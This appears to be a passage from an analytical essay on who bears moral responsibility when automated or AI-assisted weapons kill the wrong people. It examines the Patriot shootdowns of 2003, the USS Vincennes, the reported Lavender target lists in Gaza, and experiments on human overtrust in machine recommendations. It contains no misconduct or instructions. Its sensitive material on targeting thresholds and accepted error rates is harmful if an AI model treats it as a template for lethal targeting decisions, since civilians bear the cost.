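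They apply the same division of labour to weapons. Public authorities have to regulate the design, engineers have to build to the required level, and commanders have to use the weapon only in the conditions for which that level was set. Soldiers who use it outside those conditions deserve blame for the killings that follow. By this standard, the general who sent desert-tested software into the river town is to blame in the same way as the driver of the seven-ton truck. But a sign at the bridge warned the driver, and the ministry may not have given the general any such warning.

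Even a weapon used within its limits will kill some of the wrong people. Simpson and Müller consider a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. They say using it could be permissible, and that nobody would then deserve blame for the non-combatants' deaths. They accept this gap in blame on two conditions. The risk of unjust death for civilians on the other side must be lower than it would be against an all-human force, and it must be as low as technology allows. Both conditions concern the risk from the whole operation, so a system that makes half as many mistakes per attack as human crews but allows three times as many attacks would fail the first, because it would raise the expected number of wrongful attacks by half.

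A single wrongful death also cannot show whether a weapon meets the standard. Simpson and Müller make this point about an anti-malarial drug. If regulators accept hallucinations in one patient in a thousand, one hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug stays within that limit, so someone has to count the cases. The framework therefore depends on armies investigating whom they have killed.

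The Gradient objects that the framework covers only machines much less autonomous than Sparrow's, and that at higher levels of autonomy it would excuse war crimes by well-trained soldiers as an acceptable rate of failure. This is a fair defence of Sparrow's thought experiment, but it doesn't undermine the framework's use for current weapons, which the essay itself accepts. A more practical weakness is that the framework, like the Dutch council's test, requires somebody to have set clear limits.

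### Where tracing stops

If the officer is responsible because the deaths would not have happened without the order, the same reasoning applies to the ministry that bought the system, the legislators who funded it and the engineers who chose its training images. A reader commenting on Robillard's 2017 essay raised this problem, warning that the moral assessment might have to include part of the military hierarchy, with only a weak connection between each person and the result.

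Himmelreich's definition of control does not by itself limit how far back responsibility can be traced. If we describe the outcome broadly enough, as "the army has the weapon and may or may not attack with it", a legislature controls it by voting on the budget. Himmelreich avoids this by assuming an idealised army in which each level of command has its own separate area of control. Champagne and Tonkens trace responsibility only as far as whoever signed for it, which is clear but gives no reason to excuse a negligent buyer who signed nothing. Simpson and Müller do better by giving each person a specific job and blaming those who fail at it.

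Their approach works best when combined with Robillard's condition. A person's responsibility for a decision then depends on how much it changed the risk to the people who died, and on what that person knew or should have found out. The legislators who paid for the launcher software slightly raised the risk to anyone living near a future front, while the general greatly raised the risk to the people of one town. The legislators may still be to blame if, for example, they refused to pay for tests in towns. The general does not deserve less blame merely because the ministry was careless too, since blame is not a fixed quantity to share out.

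### One in a thousand and one in twenty

An invented example shows what this means in practice. A weapon system makes a wrongful attack in 1 of every 1,000 engagements in the conditions where the ministry tested it. An officer uses it somewhere else, where the rate is 1 in 20, and orders 200 engagements. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the number of engagements multiplied by the rate:

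- At the tested rate: 200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2
- At the actual rate: 200 × 1/20 = 10

The people who approved the system for its proper use accepted the first figure. The other 9.8 expected errors come from using it in a place it does not suit. This is a reason to look at the officer, and at anyone who kept the officer from learning about the difference, before the buyer or the legislature.

The numbers also affect the difference between answering for a risk and answering for each death. If the engagements are independent, the chance of no wrongful attack in all 200 is about 82 per cent at the tested rate. Two officers could make the same careful decision, and one of them could have a wrongful attack through bad luck. It is hard to see why the unlucky officer should deserve more blame. At the actual rate, the chance of no wrongful attack is about 1 in 28,000, so an officer who knows the rate knows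 that there will be victims. Not having chosen them is no more an excuse for that officer than it is for the killer with the two captives.

Part of Sparrow's objection still stands. The relatives of each victim are entitled to an explanation of that death, but the officer can explain only why the 200 engagements seemed worth about ten wrongful attacks. An approver who looked at the individual target may be able to give the relatives a more specific explanation, but there may be none to give if the weapon was fully autonomous.

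How much blame the officer deserves depends on what the officer could have known about the second rate.

**If the officer knew the error rate**, the officer knowingly accepted about ten wrongful attacks, and was reckless unless something justified them. Using the system could be justified if human crews would have made a wrongful attack in 1 of every 10 engagements and the engagements could not wait, because the system would then have halved the expected number of wrongful attacks from 20 to 10. The choice looks much worse if the officer could have waited a day for a scouting party.

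**The officer could have found out.** Here the officer is to blame for not checking, and the easier it was to check, the greater the blame. Suppose the staff had 100 recordings from the new area and already knew what each one showed. If the system made mistakes on them at the same rate of 1 in 20, there would be only about a 0.6 per cent chance that it made none, so even this small trial would almost certainly have given a warning. An officer who didn't think of running the trial was careless, but one who avoided it for fear of the result deserves nearly as much blame as one who knew.

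**The officer could not have found out.** If the officer had every reason to believe that the new area was just like the test site, the officer does not deserve blame for the first wrongful attacks, though Himmelreich would still expect the families to be given an explanation. If nobody else was at fault either, nobody deserves blame for these deaths. Alternatively, the officer may have known that the conditions were new and that nobody could measure the rate in time. That officer knowingly imposed a risk of unknown size and needs a strong reason for having done so.

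Ignorance of this kind should not last for 200 engagements. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more wrongful attacks in the first twenty engagements would be about 1 in 5,000. An officer who learns of two and orders the remaining 180 anyway can no longer rely on the ministry's figure. But the officer will learn of them only if someone checks whom the first twenty attacks killed. If the army does not check, the officer may finish all 200 in honest ignorance, and the blame shifts towards whoever decided not to check.

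## The Patriot missile system in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles. The software applied criteria that people had programmed, so it belongs to an older generation than the launcher software in the river town. But its operators were in much the same position as the approver there, with a minute or so to accept or reject a computer's classification. By 2003, the Army had been receiving warnings about the system for more than a decade.

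### An automatic mode taken from nuclear defence

In automatic mode, the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop ballistic missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was nearly autonomous. That was reasonable for a nuclear war, in which its users would have tolerated almost any risk. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft from both sides, where mistakes are easier to make. Hawley, an Army psychologist who joined the early studies of the system, reports that its software handled ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode.

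That changed in the Gulf War of 1991. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were lost, and in Hawley's view the apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automatic mode and urged the people who developed the system and its training to be careful with it, but this had no effect. The Army then cut training and manned the batteries with less experienced crews.

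This account comes from someone whose warnings went unheeded, and parts of it rest on remembered conversations, but its main point has other support. Ding (2024) reports in *Machine Failing* that operational tests had shown a Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in GMT, the date in most official documents) and had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, apparently coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one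 minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code, but received no reply. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit, so the aircraft did not reply in the encrypted Mode 4. All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although an IFF without power might not have replied in either mode.

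The crew lacked other information too. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably also have helped, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

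A person decided to fire, and the decision complied with the rules. But this case does not support the strong claim that people really judge each strike, because the crew had only a minute to decide, and the equipment that might have revealed a computer error was missing or had no codes loaded.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted another check before any engagement. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

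On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, on his way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war, saying that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

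Accounts of the launch differ. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary more closely. It reports that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", that two interceptors were launched, and that the staff violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status. In Hawley's version, the tactical director at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The director did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

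This version fits the wording NBC News quotes and explains how an order that did not mention firing could lead to a launch. If it is right, nobody knowingly decided to fire on this target, and the human decision behind the launch was the earlier one to leave the batteries in automatic mode. That decision is enough to support the weak claim.

Accounts also differ on what the operators saw. According to Central Command's summary, they mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference made the system show a missile where there was nothing, and that the interceptor, searching for its target with its own sensor, found White's aircraft instead. Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. If this happened here, the second battery's report was poor confirmation of the first, since the same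 interference may have caused both.

### Nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, but it published a summary. The Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop tactical ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The task force called this a substantial success, and the Patriot seems to have been suited to missile defence.

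The Patriot's operating procedures did not suit conditions in Iraq. They were largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. The task force considered both necessary against heavy missile attacks. Over 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and the system faced nine missiles, a ratio that the task force put at 4,000 to 1.

The task force pointed out that about 60 Patriot fire units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could lead to a death. As a rough calculation, if each of the 41,000 sorties had passed each fire unit once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and two fatal mistakes would be a rate of less than one per million. But the Patriots engaged only nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of their engagements were against their own side.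 If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, the figure would have been about 0.2 per cent.

An operator therefore had much more reason to doubt an alarm in Iraq than in the war the Army had prepared for. But according to the Ministry of Defence, the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained mainly on generic threats, rather than on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The software was also too generic. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to its base happened to meet them.

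### Decisions made before the crews sat down

Few of the decisions that led to the two shootings have a named author.

| Decision | Who made it | What the inquiries wanted instead |
|---|---|---|
| To operate largely in automatic mode | The Army, as its general practice after 1991; commanders in Iraq kept the mode after the Tornado | More operator oversight and control (Defense Science Board) |
| To classify anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria | Whoever set the criteria in the software | Much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq (Ministry of Defence) |
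| To train crews to fire early and trust the system | The Army | New training, software and displays that give operators a larger part (Defense Science Board) |
| To operate a battery before its communications equipment arrived | Unnamed; the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's air defences | Better shared information among air defence systems (Defense Science Board) |
| To go to war with an unreliable Mode 4 | The US military, which had seen it perform poorly in many exercises | A fix for Mode 4 (Defense Science Board) |
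| To write return procedures that ignored where the Patriots were | Probably planners under the US-led air operations centre, which coordinated the airspace | Closer coordination of airspace (Ministry of Defence); safe return corridors (Defense Science Board) |

The British board also recommended research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The commander who reviewed the board's findings added that crews should test the IFF after take-off and that the cockpit should show a warning for every type of failure.

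Ding traces the responsibility further back, to the way the Pentagon buys software. In 1985 Raytheon, the main contractor, won a contract to modernise the Patriot's software. It left most of the evaluation until development was nearly complete, when changing the basic design would have been slow and expensive. This helps explain why operators got a system that was hard to oversee, but Raytheon is still less responsible than the Army, which stopped following the guidance that had come with the Patriot against using its automatic mode. That later decision did more to raise the risk over Iraq, and the people who made it had more evidence.

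The problem with Mode 4 is harder to excuse than the broad criteria because the military already knew about it. The Defense Science Board task force said it "remains puzzled" that the problem never received enough support for a proper fix.

### Nobody was disciplined

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and that nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's faulty identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot, its crew or their rules. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told parliament that no single cause was to blame.

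Sources disagree about whether anyone deserved punishment for shooting down the F/A-18. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand from a general for the tactical director, who, in the board's view, had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. But in December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted", so the Army may never have issued the reprimand. White's father, a former combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

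According to the father, the interceptors destroyed the plane in less than ten seconds. Reprimanding the director for failing to stop them in that time would have put the director in a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. It would have been fairer to question the order that triggered the launch, or the arrangement that made the order so dangerous. The commanders who devised that arrangement knew about the Tornado. They kept the automatic mode, and their safeguard depended on everyone remembering that "ready" now meant "fire". This looks more like carelessness than recklessness, because they were trying to reduce a known risk while still facing ballistic missiles that might carry chemical warheads.

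### More control for the operators

After the second shooting, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the war. There were no more Iraqi missiles to stop. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists later improvements, including satellite radio at battalion level and software that classifies objects better.

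The Defense Science Board task force's main remedy for the Patriot itself was to give operators more control. That would have helped in both cases only if the operators could use it. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, worried about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". Experiments on automation bias have found the same tendency. Vane described the job to the Army Research Laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that people can stay alert under such conditions and concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Air defence systems already had to be under "positive human control", a forerunner of current US approval rules, but people claimed to meet this requirement with little more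 than "a warm body" at the controls.

By 2017 the Army had accepted that the Patriot could be wrong, and its training included incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley found that training was not much longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Other air defence crews have since made the same kind of mistake. Task & Purpose reports that in December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy jets returning from Yemen for anti-ship missiles and shot one down.

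### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and names automation bias as a primary cause. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) supports a different account. Aegis could not identify aircraft types. An operator saw a single military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and announced an Iranian F-14. The crew then entered that label into the system. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, yet crew members reported that it was descending towards the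 ship. The officer who passed this on to the captain did not check the altitude on the nearest console. The inquiry's medical experts suggested that stress had led the crew to see what they expected. Ding describes a later reconstruction in which Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and its old number went to a US aircraft that was landing, so anyone who looked up the old number may have seen a real descent. On either account, automation bias is a poor explanation, because the label came from a person and the crew did not act on the system's correct altitude for the airliner.

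The captain had less than five minutes to act after learning of the aircraft, and less than one to make the final decision. The head of Central Command sent a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false altitude. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found no culpable conduct on board and held Iran principally responsible, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn. The inquiry did not focus on the decision to deploy an Aegis cruiser in the strait. Crowe defended that decision because Aegis was the best available protection against Iran's Silkworm missiles, but he conceded that operating close to an airfield on land could severely reduce its advantages. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended looking for a way for them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer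 at the contractor RCA, told Ding he had fought for a similar indicator in the mid-1970s, but the Vincennes did not have one.

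## The Lavender target lists in Gaza

The Lavender software rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. An Israeli intelligence officer reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name it produced before approving the bombing of that person's home, usually at night. The Patriot crews had about a minute to decide because they believed a missile was on its way. Abraham (2024) revealed the software's existence in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The account relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

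The Israeli military (IDF) denies much of what they said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody outside the IDF can fully judge the reports unless it opens its systems to inspection.

### A rating from 1 to 100

According to the officers, Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. (Another system, the Gospel, marked buildings instead of people.)

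The full list of characteristics is secret. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples for such a "target machine", such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing a phone every few months or changing address often. Many civilians also change phones and addresses frequently when war drives them from their homes.

Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 lecture in which Unit 8200's head of data science and AI described a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. It used positive unlabeled learning, which trains software on examples of people the military already suspects and a much larger group of people whom nobody has classified. Because the training data includes no confirmed civilians, it is hard to estimate from that data how often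 the tool will wrongly flag a civilian.

The examples of militants used to train Lavender were also loosely chosen. A source who worked with the training team told Abraham that the examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Because Hamas governed Gaza, a rescue worker might regularly phone police and officials. Software trained to treat such a person's calls as a militant's will give high ratings to other civilians who make similar calls.

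An officer has to set a threshold before a rating makes someone a target. One of the six, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. At times they also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then began to pick out police officers and civil defence staff. The number of names on the list changed constantly, and the often-quoted figure of 37,000 was its peak.

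### The IDF's description

The AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the IDF's statement to the Guardian. The IDF said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

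The IDF (2024) published a longer description in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. According to this version, a human analyst identifies every target after examining the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer approves the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the expected civilian harm in that attack. The IDF also says that a person's presence in Lavender can never be the only basis for targeting them.

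Much of this is compatible with what the officers said, because units can skip an independent check that the army's rules demand. The IDF mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war. The IDF's denial that any system predicts membership is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, unless the lecturer meant a different tool that the IDF had since abandoned. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military has a tool that reports when a marked person enters a particular place, which is how the officers described a program called "Where's Daddy?" The organization could not document when or where the military used any of these tools.

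If the IDF's description matches practice, the strong claim holds in Gaza, and several people actually judged each strike. The six officers' account leads to very different conclusions about responsibility, which are only as reliable as the officers.

### The approval two weeks into the war

In earlier wars, the officers said, the IDF bombed only senior commanders in their homes. Somebody had to cross-check the evidence that the person held a senior position in Hamas's military wing, find their address and work out when they were there. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays the Guardian's report that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed it off. These checks were manageable for a few dozen names. After 7 October the army made every member of the military wing a target, whatever their rank, which meant tens of thousands of people.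 B. said Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

Intelligence staff at first used Lavender's lists only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, they checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then authorised officers to adopt the lists wholesale, without asking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. Abraham attributes this decision to deploy Lavender to "the army" and names no one.

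The check counts in the army's favour because the army tested the software on names from the population it would be used on, which the general in the river town never did. But whoever approved Lavender's lists had a figure for how often it was wrong and went ahead, so they cannot claim ignorance, as the general could about the launcher software's errors in a town.

For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's name meant the software had probably made a mistake. B. did dozens of these checks a day and claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". After this check, the attack could be stopped only if the expected number of civilian deaths was too high.

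B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Even the most alert officer could not have caught these mistakes by checking for a male voice, because the new user was also male.

Another officer defended the policy by saying that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". That may have been true once the army had decided to pursue tens of thousands of people at once, but no immediate threat, such as an incoming missile, required it to move that fast. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call this an induced shortage of time. They cite an earlier +972 report in which a source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Bombing a house before the suspect leaves may be urgent, but staff can check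 beforehand whether the suspect is a fighter.

### How many wrong names

Staff drew the sample from names that Lavender had already selected, so the 10 per cent is the share of selected names that were wrong. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been wrongly selected.

For an observed rate *p* in a random sample of *n* names, the usual 95 per cent interval for the true rate is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Abraham gives the sample size only as several hundred, so the table shows three possible sizes.

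| Names in the sample | Plausible error rate | Wrong names among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.8% to 14.2% | 2,200 to 5,200 |
| 400 | 7.1% to 12.9% | 2,600 to 4,800 |
| 800 | 7.9% to 12.1% | 2,900 to 4,500 |

Even the most favourable figure is more than 2,000 people. Checking more names would have narrowed the range but hardly changed the decision the army faced.

The movable threshold is a bigger problem for the estimate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sample came from a list of 20,000 names, 2,000 of them wrong. An officer then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people with weaker ratings, 30 per cent of them wrong. The list of 37,000 now contains 7,100 wrong names, or 19 per cent, but everyone still quotes the 10 per cent from the sample. The error rate could also have risen over time, since people in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, according to one source.

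The number of people the air force attacked because Lavender listed them is not public. B. spoke of "thousands", which at an error rate of 10 per cent would mean hundreds of wrong names. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it is not permitted to attack.

The arithmetic supports them, but any long bombing campaign will kill some people wrongly identified as targets, even if its target lists are compiled by hand. The stronger criticism is that the army had measured the error rate and had a slower procedure that might have lowered it, but chose to accept the errors. One source said that staff treated mistakes "statistically".

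Lavender may still have been more accurate per name than a tired analyst. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The Jerusalem Post quotes an IDF statement that its AI tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate. But Simpson and Müller's standard concerns the risk from the whole operation, which also depends on the number of names. If analysts working by hand had been wrong about one name in five, a list of 50 would have contained only 10 mistakes.

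### Why a correct label is not enough

The people who checked the sample reportedly asked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas. The test under the law of war is whether the person belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or is taking a direct part in hostilities. The IDF's own directives use these categories. If the checkers counted a civil defence worker as a Hamas operative, as happened in the training data, they recorded a civilian as a correct identification.

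Abraham's article is unclear about which standard the checkers used. One passage says that the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, and another says that the remaining 10 per cent were not members of the military wing. If, for example, 5 of every 100 names were civil servants whom the checkers had marked as correct, the true error rate would be 15 per cent, or 5,550 people.

Human Rights Watch objects to the method itself. The law presumes that a person is a civilian, but a suspicion score creates a presumption that some people are targets because of whom they know or how often they change phones. A high score may be a good reason for an analyst to start investigating someone, which is roughly the use the IDF describes, but it is a much weaker reason to conclude that the person is a target.

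Even when the person was a fighter, the sample gave no information about who else a strike might kill. The officers told Abraham that software estimated how many people were in a house by reducing the pre-war number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. Nobody watched the house to check. One source recalled bombing a building without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

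The suspect might also have left before the strike. Another source described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. The 90 per cent figure covered only the first of several steps that could fail.

### The permitted number of civilian deaths

Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed an attack on a junior suspect even if it was expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. For comparison, Abraham cites Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State. Gersten said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero civilian deaths, and an attack expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

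This limit may have mattered more than the error rate. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. In 1,000 strikes on such houses, a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 100 attacks on the wrong person. About 10,000 other people in the houses would die even if the list had no errors.

Abraham and Rachel Szor interviewed 24 anonymous Israeli military insiders for their 2026 documentary *NAZA*, which includes new testimony on these limits. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) quotes one insider who said that, under official orders, 20 civilian deaths became the benchmark for junior Hamas members. It also reports on a separate investigation, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that traced the change to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. The order let mid-ranking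 officers authorise attacks that put up to 20 civilians at risk.

The IDF acknowledges that it used numerical thresholds but says that they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive. By the witnesses' account, that decision was largely made in advance, when the thresholds were set. The order of 7 October, as described, is compatible with both accounts.

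*NAZA* strengthens the evidence about casualty limits more than the evidence about Lavender. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the film for omitting independent verification and notes that the witnesses cover various subjects, and that one describes an AI system for identifying Hamas operatives. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that intelligence officers see early estimates, not final decisions. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some witnesses took part in final authorisation. Abraham is behind both the film and the 2024 article, so the film is not fully independent confirmation of the article. Arab News' *Can an Israeli film change the debate* says somebody would still have to test the testimony against targeting files and operational records.

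### Who answers for a wrong name

By the IDF's description, responsibility falls first on the analysts, because they identify the targets and its directives require them to examine each one independently. An analyst who skipped that examination to save effort deserves blame. But the officers said their superiors expected them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. If so, blaming the analyst alone would put them in a moral crumple zone.

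The analysts were still in a worse moral position than the Patriot crews, who believed that their alarms were real. Someone who approves 40 names a day and knows that one in ten is wrong can expect about four of them to be mistakes. Some junior staff also made much larger decisions. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen, and later thought this was a serious decision for someone at that level to make.

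The commander who approved the lists bears more responsibility. If the officers are right, the commander knew roughly how often the lists were wrong, made it policy to accept those errors, and left in place a check that could not correct them. Whether that amounts to a crime depends on how the law treats recklessness.

Anyone defending the attacks would have to show that they were worth the risk to civilians, and the officers' own descriptions make that difficult. One called the junior suspects "garbage targets", and three said that the army used only unguided bombs on them, to save more expensive ones. (The IDF says that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that it chose weapons partly on humanitarian grounds.) If a target was not worth a guided bomb or ten minutes of an analyst's time, it is hard to see how attacking it could be worth a one in ten chance of bombing the wrong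 family.

Whoever lowered the threshold took a further risk, because the sample staff had drawn supported using Lavender only at the higher threshold. The army would have needed a new sample to know the error rate at the lower one. The officers who set the limit on civilian deaths bear a separate responsibility, which extends to strikes on people Lavender had identified correctly.

The demand for more targets came partly from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets."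 By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. The exchange helps explain why officers felt pressed to lower the threshold, but it doesn't show that Netanyahu knew about Lavender or its error rate.

After earlier assassinations, Israeli intelligence had checked whether the target was dead and how many civilians had been killed, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The officers said the army decided to skip these checks for junior suspects to save time. It therefore had no routine way to discover that the error rate had risen, and it may be unable to tell many families why their relatives died.

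Neither Abraham's article nor the IDF's description identifies anyone who has been held responsible for wrongly listing someone. The IDF says that it investigates exceptional incidents, but an error that the policy allowed for in advance is not exceptional. Los Tiempos' *NAZA* (2026) includes a statement by the film's directors that their subject is the orders and policies, not departures from them. Netanyahu has demanded the prosecution of the soldiers who spoke to the film-makers. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), by Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis which concludes that Lavender violates the law of war.

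## Experiments on people who approve an AI's recommendation

Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds approving each name recommended by the AI system Lavender, and one felt like a rubber stamp. An approver contributes to the decision only by rejecting wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones. An officer who rejected a tenth of targets at random would slow the work without making it more accurate. Approvers' contribution is hard to measure in a real war because often nobody establishes which targets were wrong. Experiments can measure it because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong.

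### Drone targets and a robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 university students, then repeated it online with 423 American adults. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one with a mark for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one picture again without its mark, and had to recall which mark it had and say how sure they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they did not know that it disagreed in half the rounds regardless of the right answer.

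Nearly everyone kept their answer when the robot agreed. When it disagreed, the students reversed theirs in 58 per cent of cases and the online group in 67 per cent. In those rounds, the students' accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent and the online group's from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance.

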